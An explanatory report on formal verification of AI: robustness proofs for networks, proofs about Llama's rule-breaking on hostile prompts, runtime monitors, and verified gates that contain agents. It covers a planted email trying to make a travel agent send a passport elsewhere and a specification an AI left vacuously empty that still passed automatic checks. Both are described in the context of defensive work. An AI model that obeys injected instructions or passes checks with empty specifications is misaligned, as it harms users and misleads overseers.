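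A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its cases allow only one pixel to change. If the permitted change is small enough, most units stay on or stay off, so there are few to split. The vision transformers have about one two-thousandth as many weights, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on more than a third of their cases. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, contain operations harder to bound than ReLUs. The transformers in this benchmark had already been simplified to make verification feasible, with fewer layers and one operation replaced, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

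The properties proved are also limited. Most are local robustness, meaning that the answer stays the same when a particular input changes slightly. A proof of local robustness doesn't show that the answer is right, and it doesn't apply to new images. For the chatbot filter, researchers used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers and drew a box around the numbers for its rephrasings. They then verified a small classifier on the whole box, but did not verify the language model.

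Training a network to be verifiable can reduce its accuracy. In one benchmark of image classifiers trained this way, where each pixel's brightness could change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, a typical classifier labelled 57% of ordinary images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was both correct and robust for 35% of them. A law requiring proofs of robustness would therefore push developers towards networks that make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, at least with current methods.

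### Wrong verdicts and rounding errors

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some gave wrong answers in the competition. Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong answers by NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 by a new tool whose author traced the poor result to a late bug in its counterexamples. The winner gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. An AI coding assistant wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, and the organisers detected no wrong answers from it.

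The true number of errors may be higher. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they often learn that a "proved" verdict is wrong only when another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, while the next best tool reported 123. That may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed the cases for which they found a counterexample, so a false proof would be hard to expose. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

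A certificate regime would need checkable proofs as well as these verdicts. The competition requires a counterexample when a tool reports a violation, but no proof when a tool reports success. Until tools provide proofs, anyone who relies on a reported success, including a regulator, has to trust the entire verifier. A proof certificate would require trust only in a small proof checker. Ladner and colleagues make proof output a long-term goal.

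Rounding causes a separate problem. Most verifiers analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$. In standard double precision, rounding down turns $2^{53} + 1$ into $2^{53}$, so the computer gets 0 instead of 1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. Different chips and software add numbers in different orders, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network.

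Ladner and colleagues changed the competition rules because of rounding, although they don't trace any of the wrong verdicts to it. Earlier rules allowed a counterexample to miss the specification by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to satisfy the specification exactly, on a fixed version of the software, before it can overrule another tool's proof. The organisers admit that borderline cases may still give different results on another system.

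An alternative is to verify the network's actual program code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tried general software verifiers on 912 such problems. The most successful tool, in its best setting, answered 375 correctly, raised false alarms on 69, and gave no answer on the rest. Developers can also leave a safety margin larger than any plausible rounding error, but only when the property holds comfortably.

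### Learned certificates for machines

Proving that a network gives sensible advice does not prove that the machine stays safe. Katz and colleagues did not establish whether an aircraft that follows the ACAS Xu advice avoids collisions, which depends on how both aircraft move over many decisions. Proving that would require an invariant, as the proof for the car did.

Engineers often write such an invariant as a barrier function, $h$, which is negative in every unsafe state. If $h$ is zero or more now, the controller keeps it there after the next step. For the car, $h$ is the gap minus the stopping distance.

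A Lyapunov function shows that a machine settles at its target. The function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step until the machine reaches the target. Suppose a controller halves a drone's displacement $x$ from its hovering point each second. Then $V(x) = |x|$ is a Lyapunov function, because $|x/2|$ is less than $|x|$ everywhere except at the target. This function is also a small neural network, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

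When a neural network controls the machine, there is often no simple formula for a barrier or Lyapunov function. Developers can instead train a second network to act as that function, then use a verifier to check that it meets the conditions in every state. If the verifier finds a state where a condition fails, they can add that state to the training data and retrain the second network. Nobody has to trust the training process, because the verifier checks the result.

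The competition included 12 learned safety certificates for simple control tasks, with 1,000 to 4,000 weights each. Three tools settled all of them, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. Another benchmark had 80 cases about a Lyapunov function for a small drone moving in a vertical plane. The best tools proved 68 and found counterexamples to 12.

All these machines have states of only two to six numbers, such as positions and speeds. The conditions have to hold over the whole range of states, which grows quickly with each additional number. Dividing each number's range into ten parts gives a million combinations for six numbers and $10^{20}$ for 20. A robot that steers by camera takes in thousands of numbers at once. The proof also depends on the world model. In the drone benchmark, this is another neural network trained to imitate the drone's physics, so the proof applies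 to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

### Proofs through interpretability

Bounding methods work through a network's arithmetic without using any knowledge of what its parts do. With that knowledge, researchers might be able to write much shorter proofs. Gross and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to pick the largest number from a list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

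The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million lists, and each extra number multiplies the total by 64. An explanation of how the network works can replace much of this computation. If a researcher can show that the network attends mostly to the largest number and then copies it, the proof only has to bound how far the network departs from that description. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to turn an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Better explanations give shorter proofs and higher minimums, so the method also measures how good an explanation is.

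Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle was what they call "structureless errors", the small errors left over from the part of the network that their explanation didn't cover. In practice these may largely cancel out, but a proof has to cover the case where they all push towards the wrong answer, and their total grows as they pass through the network. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for a guarantee about the typical case, but that would no longer be a proof. Their networks had a single layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model.

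Later work has tried to make explanations checkable by machine. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, extracts the part of a transformer that performs one task and turns claims about it into statements that an automatic solver can check over a finite set of inputs. *Spec2Weights* (2026) instead starts with a specification and uses a language model to write a network's weights from it, which makes the resulting network easier to relate to a stated purpose.

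Tegmark and Omohundro hope to go further and replace the network with verified code, as Tegmark and Liu did for binary addition. Doing this for a whole language model would require a nearly complete account of what it has learned, which researchers are not close to having. Anthropic's interpretability team writes of these models on its website, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally", and in December 2026 the team said that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, described a comparable shift towards work that researchers can test on today's models. Partial explanations can still help find problems, but a proof has to cover the worst case for everything they leave out.

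### What has been proved about language models

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, appears to be the largest language model with a published proof about its behaviour. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on how often the model breaks a rule when it answers a particular prompt.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability for every possible next token. BEAVER explores the resulting tree of responses, starting with the most likely. If one complete response has probability 0.6 and obeys the rule, another has probability 0.3 and breaks it, and the remaining 0.1 is unexplored, then the model obeys the rule with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. Further exploration narrows this range, and the limits are valid whenever the search stops. Random sampling would give an estimate but could easily miss rare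 responses.

Wadhwa and colleagues posed 300 prompts for each task, many of them designed to provoke bad behaviour, and called a prompt "safe" if the model obeyed the rule at least 90% of the time. On toxic language, BEAVER proved Llama unsafe on 279 prompts and safe on one, and left 20 undecided. On insecure computer code, it proved Llama unsafe on 155 prompts and safe on 25, and left 120 undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes.

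These are real proofs about a large model, but they are very narrow. The responses in these two tests were at most 32 tokens long, roughly a sentence or two, and the search grows rapidly with length. The limits apply to one way of choosing tokens and would not carry over to another setting. The rule for toxicity is a score from another trained network, so the specification is itself a learned component. BEAVER can prove that a prompt is safe, but most of its definite results for Llama showed that the model was unsafe, and those results would help a regulator refuse a certificate but not issue one.

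The larger gap is that each proof covers only one prompt, while users can type anything. Wadhwa and colleagues also estimated how often Llama fails across many prompts, and found with 95% confidence that at least 46% of the hostile prompts in their insecure-code test were unsafe. But this figure comes from a random sample, so it doesn't measure how often Llama would fail against an attacker who picks prompts deliberately.

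Covering many inputs at once requires bounds on the network itself, and the models studied this way are far smaller. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to extend explanations from a single input to a range of nearby inputs, and the largest model it uses is GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights. "Nearby" usually means small changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. Most such changes don't correspond to any text a user could type, and a harmless rewording may lie well outside the range.

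Some results also contain an unproved step. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) tested a method for certifying changes to GPT-2's weights, and all 50 changes the method approved were safe by its measure. However, the guarantee requires a limit on how quickly the model's performance can change, which the study estimated from random trials. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee fails.

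Nobody has proved a broad safety property of a general-purpose language model across all prompts. A law that required such a proof today would effectively ban these models, unless it allowed developers to check the model's actions instead.

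## Checking each action of an unverified model

A language model cannot spend money or delete a file by itself. Another program has to carry out these actions, and that program can be ordinary code, which engineers know how to verify. If the code provably blocks every payment that would exceed a budget, the model cannot overspend, whatever it outputs. A developer could therefore leave the model unverified and seek a certificate for the program that carries out its actions.

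### Monitors and backup controllers

Engineers already protect some machines this way. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce a general pattern in which an unverified main controller runs the machine until a monitor finds that its commands would be unsafe, and then a backup controller takes over. The main controller can be a person, as it was here, or a neural network.

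The best-known version, called Simplex, dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a form in which engineers certify the monitor and the backup in advance and leave the main controller uncertified. The car's braking check follows the same pattern, with full braking as the backup. The guarantee does not depend on the main controller, but *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that it holds only if both certified parts run correctly.

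The monitor uses only the machine's state and the proposed command, so a more complex main controller doesn't make the safety proof any harder. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, because an aircraft whose monitor had to intervene every few minutes would be of little use, even if it never crashed.

Later designs do some of the safety checking while the system runs. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced advance verification of the backup with checks during operation, so the backup could itself be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), the unverified main controller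 may leave the region where engineers know that the backup works if it first demonstrates that doing so is safe.

A monitor also needs accurate information about the machine's surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider guaranteed safe AI speculative and would rather surround AI with simpler guards. They find that guards work much better for some machines than for others. A drone that must stay inside a block of airspace needs only conventional navigation and guidance to locate it and turn it back, and engineers can verify both. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, which usually takes another trained network, so its checks are only as good as that network's perception of the road. Simple automatic braking avoids this problem but covers only some hazards. One study sorted 5.9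 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. Where possible, they would change the job, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose that large general-purpose models in cars and drones should turn sensor data into an explicit description of the scene rather than control the machine directly. The description would include how uncertain each item is, and other software could check it. The main controller would have a monitor and a verified backup. This is a research agenda, and Zheng and colleagues accept that errors in perception would carry over into the description.

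Perception is less of a problem for an AI agent that makes payments, because a program can read an account balance exactly.

### A proof for each action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) extends proof-carrying code to AI agents that act by calling tools, such as email or a payment service. The design resembles the provable contract that Omohundro described, but it runs as software and needs no special chips.

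In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent, which might favour hotels that pay the agency a commission. The two sides agree on three clauses that must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- Every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
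- The passport goes only to the consulate.

The ratings come from an AI model and a prompt that both sides choose in advance. A program called the Airlock holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros, and the agent can act only through the Airlock's tools. Before they sign, both sides can verify which version of the Airlock is running.

Each tool comes with a model of its effects, which lists every state the tool might produce, including states partway through and after a failure. For instance, when the agent books a room for 900 euros, the recorded spending may stay the same or rise by 900 euros.

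Before an action can go ahead, the Airlock writes the statement that the agent has to prove. Let $C(s)$ mean that the state $s$ obeys every clause, and let $D(s, s')$ mean that the action could lead from $s$ to $s'$. The agent sees only part of the state, since the contents of the passport, for example, stay hidden. It has to prove that for every state $s$ that obeys the clauses and fits what it can see,

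$$D(s, s') \Rightarrow C(s') \quad \text{for every } s'.$$

In other words, no possible outcome of the action would break a clause, whatever the hidden parts of the state contain. The agent must also prove that the tool's model covers the action, because the statement would be trivially true of an action for which the model listed no outcomes. For a booking, the proof must show that the hotel's rating is at least 7 and that the price is within the remaining budget.

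The agent supplies its proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It can write the proof itself or get it from another program. If the Airlock's proof checker accepts the proof, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise, the Airlock blocks the action and returns an error message, and the agent can try another proof or another action. The table shows part of the example.

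| Proposed action | What the agent has to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros | It has a rating of at least 7 | Refused: no rating yet (it later gets 5) |
| Book Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros | 8 is at least 7, and 0 + 900 is at most 2,000 | Booked |
| Send the passport to an address given in an email | The address is the consulate's | Refused |
| Collect the fee while the visa is pending | All three nights are booked and the visa is granted | Refused |
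| Collect the fee after the visa arrives | Same | 300 euros paid to the agency |

The Airlock blocks both actions because the required statements are false, and a false statement has no valid proof. It does not have to detect that the agent chose Belvedere because of a commission, or that the email was an attempt to steal the passport.

Other safeguards for agents apply fixed rules, such as a limit of 600 euros a night. That limit would keep the trip within budget, but it would also block one night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which total only 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their gate is the least restrictive safe one. Given the same tool models and the same view of the state, any rule that never allows an unsafe action allows only actions whose statement is true. For this contract, the gate has little advantage over a program that keeps a running total and looks up ratings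 and addresses, which could make the same decisions without proofs. Proofs are worthwhile when a clause is too complicated for a program to decide on the spot.

The state may change while the agent is writing a proof, so the Airlock keeps running its own control routine, which waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract, like a backup controller. The agent proves that its action will still be safe after a certain number of these control steps, and the proof expires after that.

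Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the control routine with a cap on a cloud-computing bill. Suppose the cap is 1,000 euros, the jobs cost up to 60 euros an hour, and stopping them takes up to half an hour. The Airlock must keep 30 euros in reserve to pay for the shutdown. If it checks once an hour, it can leave the jobs running only while the bill is at most 910 euros, because the hour until the next check and the half hour to stop the jobs could add 90 euros.

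### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem is that every clause holds from the start of the contract until it closes, including partway through an action, whatever the agent requests and whatever proofs it submits. The argument is the same as for the car. The clauses are the invariant, and every accepted action and every step of the control routine preserves them.

Another theorem covers how the contract ends. The contract may never start because its starting conditions are not met. If it starts, it can close with payment to the agency, which requires a proof that the job is complete, or the Airlock can terminate it and refund the fee. If the contract sets a deadline, one of these closing procedures begins by then. The family cannot withhold a fee that the agent has proved it earned.

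These results concern the Airlock's records. Another theorem extends them to the real bank account and passport, provided the records stay accurate and the clauses capture what the parties want to protect. This theorem applies to every agent, including a hostile one.

None of the theorems guarantees that the trip will happen. If the agent cannot find its proofs, it will book nothing, and the family will get the fee back at the deadline.

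Ciliberto and colleagues wrote the definitions and proofs in Lean, which checked them, and published the code. They propose AI assistants that would draft clauses from a client's wishes and look for absurd trips that satisfy those clauses, such as a flight to one city and a hotel in another, but they have not built or evaluated these assistants. They also have not measured how often agents can find the proofs in time, or at what cost. They say a fair test should count refusals and completed tasks as well as violations, because a gate that refused everything would never break a contract.

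### Proving the gate once

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verify the software that connects a model to its tools. They do this once, before the model runs, and do not ask the agent for proofs. Their test case is PocketFlow, a very small framework for building AI agents. The policy they proved allows the agent to read files only inside a chosen folder, use only tools on an approved list and take only a limited number of steps.

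The proof is written in Dafny, the language that Tegmark and Liu used for binary addition. It represents the model as a procedure with no code, so Dafny has to consider any action that the framework accepts, in any order. The proof starts with a simple description of the framework that obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions. It then shows that each step in a more detailed description matches a step in the simple one, so the detailed version obeys the policy too. Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds and translated the verified code into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python program let through only the permitted ones.

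This guarantee does not depend on the model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what people want. The proof covers every sequence of actions the model can produce, whether the model is helpful, confused or hostile. A more capable model may choose its actions more cleverly, but the proof still covers them. PocketFlow's interface has four kinds of action, so proving this is far easier than proving something about a network for every possible prompt.

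The certificate's guarantee still depends on a trusted base of parts that must be correct. These include the policy, the match between the actions in the proof and their real effects, the short piece of code that passes the model's choices to the framework, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. The verifier is a much larger program than a proof checker, so the Airlock has an advantage here.

An AI system wrote the specification and the proof. Moon and Varshney hid the framework's code from the AI while it wrote the safety property, so that it could not just describe what the code already did. When they let it see the code of a second agent program, which did not fit their template well, the AI left part of the description empty. The requirement on that part was true only because it applied to nothing, yet the automatic quality checks passed it. Someone therefore has to read what the certificate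 requires, which is feasible for a policy as short as PocketFlow's.

### What has to be true outside the proof

Both designs assume that the agent can affect protected things only through the gate. To isolate the agent, the Airlock runs it in a sandbox and holds the passport and payment credentials itself. Moon and Varshney also recommend a conventional sandbox around their framework. Isolation saves work too, because engineers can study each tool without an agent and rely on the results for every agent they connect later.

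The tool models must cover everything that can happen while a tool runs, including changes the agent did not cause. If a relative can withdraw up to 200 euros from the same account during a payment, an agent with 2,000 euros can count on only 1,800. A model may include outcomes that never happen, but each one makes safety harder to prove, and a model that allowed for any outcome would block every action.

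The records have to match the world too. For payments, the Airlock writes down the most that a purchase could cost before it sends the instruction, because the charge might arrive before any acknowledgement. The payment provider then sets a spending limit on that instruction, for example by issuing a single-use virtual card. For every purchase,

$$\text{amount charged} \le \text{card limit} \le \text{amount recorded}.$$

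Adding up the purchases shows that the family never pays more than the recorded total, which the clauses keep within 2,000 euros. This holds only if the provider enforces its card limits, and no proof about the Airlock can establish that it does. Similarly, the Airlock can confirm that a booking message is authentic, but it can't guarantee that the hotel will hold the room.

Ciliberto and colleagues note that such connections to outside services are a known source of failure even in verified systems. They want the parties to record each remaining assumption, the evidence for it, and who is responsible for it before signing. A court or an insurer would find that list useful if something went wrong.

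### Actions that suit a gate, and text that does not

Payments suit a gate well because the amount and payee are exact, a single program can hold the credentials, and refusing a payment is usually harmless. File access is similar, since a policy can specify a file's location or who may receive it. Moon and Varshney stress that the list of possible actions should be narrow. A gate can check a request to read a particular file more easily than a request to run any command, which could do almost anything.

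Refusing a command is often not enough to keep a machine safe. An aircraft cannot pause in mid-air while its controller searches for a proof, so it needs a backup that can keep it safe and a monitor that switches to the backup early enough. These are easier to provide for a robot in a fenced area than for a car in city traffic.

A gate works poorly for advice, persuasion and open-ended conversation. A payment does harm by moving money, which a model of the tool can describe in advance, but the harm from a misleading sentence depends on what the reader comes to believe and then does, and nobody has a model of readers that could support a proof. Moon and Varshney therefore leave truthfulness, deception and manipulation outside their guarantee. A gate could ensure that a medical chatbot replies only to the right patient and doesn't attach anyone else's records, but not that its advice is correct.

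The parties could agree on a second AI model to score each reply, as the travel contract does for hotels, and the gate could provably block any reply that scored below 7. The proof would show only that each reply let through had scored at least 7. The advice could still be bad, because the second model is also unverified.

Text with a precise meaning is easier to check. If the chatbot had to enter a dose as a number, the gate could compare it with a safe maximum for that patient. If the chatbot wrote a program, the program could come with its own proof. A law that accepted a certified gate in place of a certified model could therefore work for payment agents and some robots, but would leave most of what a chatbot says uncertified.

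## What proofs cost and how far AI has lowered the cost

A gate protects people only if its own code is correct, but a law can hardly require proof of that if each proof takes specialists years to write, as it did until recently. AI systems now write proofs so quickly that most of a certificate's cost comes from its other parts, especially the specification.

### What it cost to verify seL4

seL4 is a very small kernel that keeps the programs on a computer from interfering with one another. A machine-checked proof, first published in 2009, shows that its C code does what its specification requires on every input. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counts 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of proof and about 25 person-years of work. Roughly 12 of those years went into verifying the kernel itself, and most of the rest into tools and proof libraries. Even so, the original proof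 left out the assembly code and the code that starts the machine.

That works out at about 350 lines of C per person-year, so a program of 500,000 lines would take more than 1,400 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large projects suggesting that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. Donaldson switched from formal verification to random testing around 2014 because of problems of scale.

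Changes were expensive too. When the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, redoing the proofs took around a person-year.

Many systems can share the cost of verifying one kernel. Proofcraft, a company that works on the seL4 kernel's proofs, explains in its *News* (2026) that the kernel's isolation stops an attack on an unimportant application from spreading to a critical one. Engineers can therefore verify only the kernel and the critical programs.

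### Professional attacks on verified systems

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried this approach on real machines in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Professional testers attacked systems, including a crewed helicopter, that contained seL4 and other verified components. Ammann reports that the verified components withstood sustained attack.

This is better evidence than a proof alone, because attackers can target the assumptions behind a proof as well as the code. But it was only a test, and it does not show that the rest of the software on board was secure. Ammann thinks HACMS showed what was possible in principle, but that the labour of writing proofs kept the approach from spreading to larger systems.

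### How well AI writes proofs about software

A proof checker rejects any invalid step, so an AI model's wrong guesses waste only time and computing power. Donaldson noticed that the models got markedly better at writing proofs in late 2025.

Researchers measure this ability with "vericoding" tasks, in which a model must write a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), the best single model succeeded on 76% of a set of tasks in Dafny, 31% of a set in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 38% of 4,006 tasks in Lean. Dafny finds much of each proof automatically, whereas a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of the argument.

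Models do better when the code already exists. DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore missing proof hints, such as invariants, to existing programs. The best score rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) cites a success rate of over 80% on 849 proof tasks from eight Rust projects.

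Many of these benchmarks, like the earlier VERINA, test one function at a time. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) is a harder test, with 43 multi-part programs containing 743 functions and 2,705 properties to prove. One property of a bank ledger, for instance, is that a new account has a balance of zero. A program counted as solved only if the agent proved every property, since a bug could violate any property left unproved.

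The best agent solved 27 of the 43, and no agent solved ten of them. Most of the failures involved properties that depend on several parts of a program at once. The agents tried to prove each property separately, when they needed to build intermediate results that the proofs could share. Writing their own code sometimes helped, because they could choose a simpler algorithm that was easier to verify. On the harder programs, however, their rewrites often broke proofs elsewhere.

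AI agents can do very well inside a project that people have already organised. Kan and Kan (2026) report in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 318 lemmas (intermediate theorems) from one existing library without expert help, while earlier AI provers had managed barely one in eight. Humans still had to supply the novel strategies in a 39,000-line proof about the smart-contract language Move, while AI handled repairs and routine cases, according to slides by the Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean.

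### The largest AI-written software proofs

Two projects from autumn 2026 are far larger than anything in the benchmarks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed them random inputs and check for crashes. The researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved that no input up to a certain size would cause a crash. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed.

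Because the specifications reused the tests, they took almost no work to write, but they were also narrow, so a library that returned a wrong answer without crashing could still pass. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees also apply only to particular entry points and a model of a computer.

The largest AI-written proof about a single program appears to be Google DeepMind's work on Signal, the encrypted messaging service. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean, although the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives over three million. One AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and other agents searched for proofs on their own. The proofs show, for example,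 that stealing a user's current keys does not reveal earlier messages. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a small program for one-to-one messaging built on Signal's library, not the whole library.

| Verified software | Who wrote the proof | Lines of proof | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel (2009) | People | 200,000 | The C code meets a full specification |
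| 123 libraries (October 2026) | AI | 180 million | 239 entry points never crash on inputs under 64 MB |
| Signal messaging program (November 2026) | AI | 6.5 million | Messages stay secret and come from the right person |

At the seL4 team's pace of 8,000 lines of proof per person-year, the Signal proof would have taken over 800 person-years. AI-written proofs may well be wordier, which would make the true saving in labor smaller but still enormous. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* gives a direct estimate for an easier job, translating the 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another. This took about two days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Theorem Labs was estimating its own success, on a task where a computer could automatically check each translation.

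Most developers have not seen savings like these. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (May 2026), a thesis that Tegmark supervised, Yao observed that verified code was still rare in production because it was so expensive. Donaldson points out that only people with access to the best models benefit, and that the computing costs are high. Large AI companies would therefore find it easiest to meet a legal requirement for proofs, at least at first.

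### Why success in mathematics carries over only partly

In November 2026 Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six proof checkers have accepted it and no human has read it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to produce a Lean proof of that theorem, which people had already proved on paper. Mathematicians had expected the formalization to take years.

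Proofs are still quick to check. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a checker that can check Lean's main library of mathematics in about 100 seconds. AI agents are also good at finding flaws in the official checker, so Lean now comes with several others, including one that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision.

A proof's length is therefore no longer a good reason to think that AI cannot find it. But while mathematicians had agreed for generations on a short, precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody had a ready-made statement of what it means for Signal's machine code to be secure. The Signal proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves, and an error there could make the result misleading. Similar errors can occur in mathematics, where Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290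 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its papers did not state the theorem the paper claimed.

A proof about software has to follow particular code, which leaves less freedom than mathematicians have in proving a theorem. Ye and colleagues note that such a proof must deal with the program's data types and its effects on the rest of the computer. Unlike a theorem, a program may also change after the proof is finished, and the proof may then need to be redone. For a car or a drone, someone has to find out how the machine behaves before proving anything about it.

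### How Safeguarded AI changed course

AI's progress disrupted the plans of Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024. ARIA hoped to win support for gatekeepers by showing that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The programme, now led by Ammann, has a budget of £59 million. The original plan set aside £18 million of this for a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeepers would need, and paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing proposals.

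In November 2025 ARIA cancelled that competition shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and then the programme's director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Many of the abilities the programme wanted to fund seemed likely to arrive soon anyway, and Dalrymple thought probably none of the applicants would be chosen. A colleague suggested stopping the competition immediately, and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

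ARIA moved the money into tools that any AI model could use to write and check proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from attacks over the internet. HACMS was the precedent, and its former leader, Kathleen Fisher, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

Ammann, who took over as director, set out the new plan in May 2026, when international agreement on gatekeepers looked less likely than before. The plan puts cybersecurity first, partly because AI is making attackers more capable. Funded teams build verified software in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks it, much as the HACMS testers did.

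Donaldson's ARIA-funded Keystone project aims to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. This software has an unusually clear specification, because a model's weights and the preceding text determine the calculation of the next token. A proof could show that the software performs that calculation correctly, but not that the model's answers are safe.

The programme assumed that AI would make proofs much cheaper and that governments would agree to require gatekeepers. The first assumption has held up better than the second. If governments do not agree, cheaper proofs can still protect the systems that a dangerous AI might attack, but they do not stop anyone from running such an AI.

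### What remains expensive

In *The proof is in the spec*, written for a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. Before anyone can verify a queue shared by several parts of a program, for example, somebody has to decide whether the proof should show that items stay in order, that memory stays intact, or both, and whether it should allow for the computer running out of memory. AI can draft these choices, but not yet reliably. In one study they cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of mathematical statements were valid Lean, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original.

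People therefore still have to review what AI drafts. For Signal, reviewing the 26,000 trusted lines at 100 lines an hour would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. That is far less than the 25 person-years for seL4, and a later project could reuse the rules for the processor. But the reviewer has to understand both cryptography and Lean, and few people do. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that still had errors despite a correct proof, because nobody had specified the relevant property.

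Building an accurate model can be a large job even for ordinary software. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy the main program that runs Python code into Lean, function by function. After 613,318 lines, they had covered 16% of it. The theorems are about the copy, so the agents also had to compare each function with the original on tens of thousands of inputs. The work was worthwhile as a search for bugs, producing 418 reports.

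Modelling the physical world is harder still, because the evidence comes from measurement. An AI that writes proofs faster does not shorten the tests engineers still have to run on a car's brakes. Dalrymple turned to cybersecurity partly because feedback comes much sooner in information technology. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

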